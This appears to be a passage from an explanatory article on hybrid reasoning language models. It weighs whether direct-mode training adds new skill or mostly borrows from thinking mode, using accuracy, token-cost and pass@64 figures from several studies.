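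Others see useful ability that training has unlocked. After training, Zhu and colleagues' model more than doubled its direct-mode accuracy on AIME problems, using less than half the tokens of thinking mode. Dividing tokens by accuracy gives about 15,900 tokens per correct direct answer before training and 16,700 after, compared with 22,000 to 24,000 in thinking mode. Accuracy therefore rose almost in proportion to the length of the direct answers. Developers also train in direct mode because it takes less compute, and the benefits can carry over to thinking mode. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in direct mode to handle problems that unfold over several messages. The model's average score rose from 0.589 to 0.669 in direct mode and from 0.761 to 0.884 in thinking mode.

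But a user who wants more reasoning can already turn thinking on. To show that direct-mode training is better, researchers would have to compare it with thinking mode limited to the same 7,200 tokens, and Zhu and colleagues do not report that comparison. The trade-off is also worse on easier problems. In Wang and colleagues' matched test on MATH500, the direct-only copy used about 800 tokens per correct answer and the hybrid about 3,800. Unlocked reasoning seems to be worth the extra tokens on contest problems, where brief answers usually fail, but much less so on problems that brief answers usually solve.

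Zhu and colleagues, like Liu and Honavar, make a narrower objection, to treating the whole gain as a new skill when much of it comes from thinking mode, and not to longer or more accurate direct answers themselves. Their evidence comes mainly from the experiments inside the network, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* has a similar result from a different kind of test. Reinforcement learning made an 8-billion-parameter model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55.0 to 67.6 percent, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0 percent.

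However, some of the gain that survived counter-steering could be new skill. The results from *Breaking Contextual Inertia* are also hard to explain as leakage alone. If training in direct mode only reactivated thinking mode, thinking mode should not have improved by 12 points. That paper's tasks were different from AIME, so both findings can be right. Researchers could address the objection by reporting the original model's thinking-mode accuracy and the token counts alongside any direct-mode gain.
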